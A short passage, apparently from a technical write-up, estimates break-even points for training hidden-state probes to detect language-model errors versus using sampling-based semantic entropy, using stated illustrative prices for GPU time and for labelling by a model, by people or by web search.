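The break-even points below use made-up but reasonable prices. They assume a GPU costs $2.50 an hour and the alternative is semantic entropy with five samples at Li and colleagues' speeds. Sampling then costs about 0.3 cents per short answer, or 3.4 cents per 500-token text.

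| Training data | Assumed price per label | Labelling bill | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 short answers, labelled by a language model | $0.002 | $0.50 | About 160 |
| 250 short answers, labelled by people | $1.00 | $250 | About 82,000 |
| 2,000 long texts, checked by web search | $0.50 | $1,000 | About 30,000 |

A probe recovers the cost of automatic labels almost at once but takes much longer to recover the cost of human labels. A server that samples ten times more efficiently would make every break-even point ten times higher. However, sampling methods also need some labelled answers to choose a cut-off. If both methods need 100 human labels for this, only the probe's other 150 are an extra cost, and the break-even point in the second row falls to about 49,000 questions.

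This cost also recurs when the model changes, because a probe reads the hidden states of one model. A new model needs a new probe and usually new labels for its own answers. A service that switches models every 50,000 questions would never recover the $250 in the second row through compute savings alone. The cost can also recur when the kind of question changes, since probes often lose accuracy on unfamiliar data.

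The probe costs at least as much to run as perplexity or a single-pass geometric score, so savings on running costs can never cover the cost of labelling. Labels are then worth buying only if catching the extra errors that the probe finds is worth more than the labels cost.
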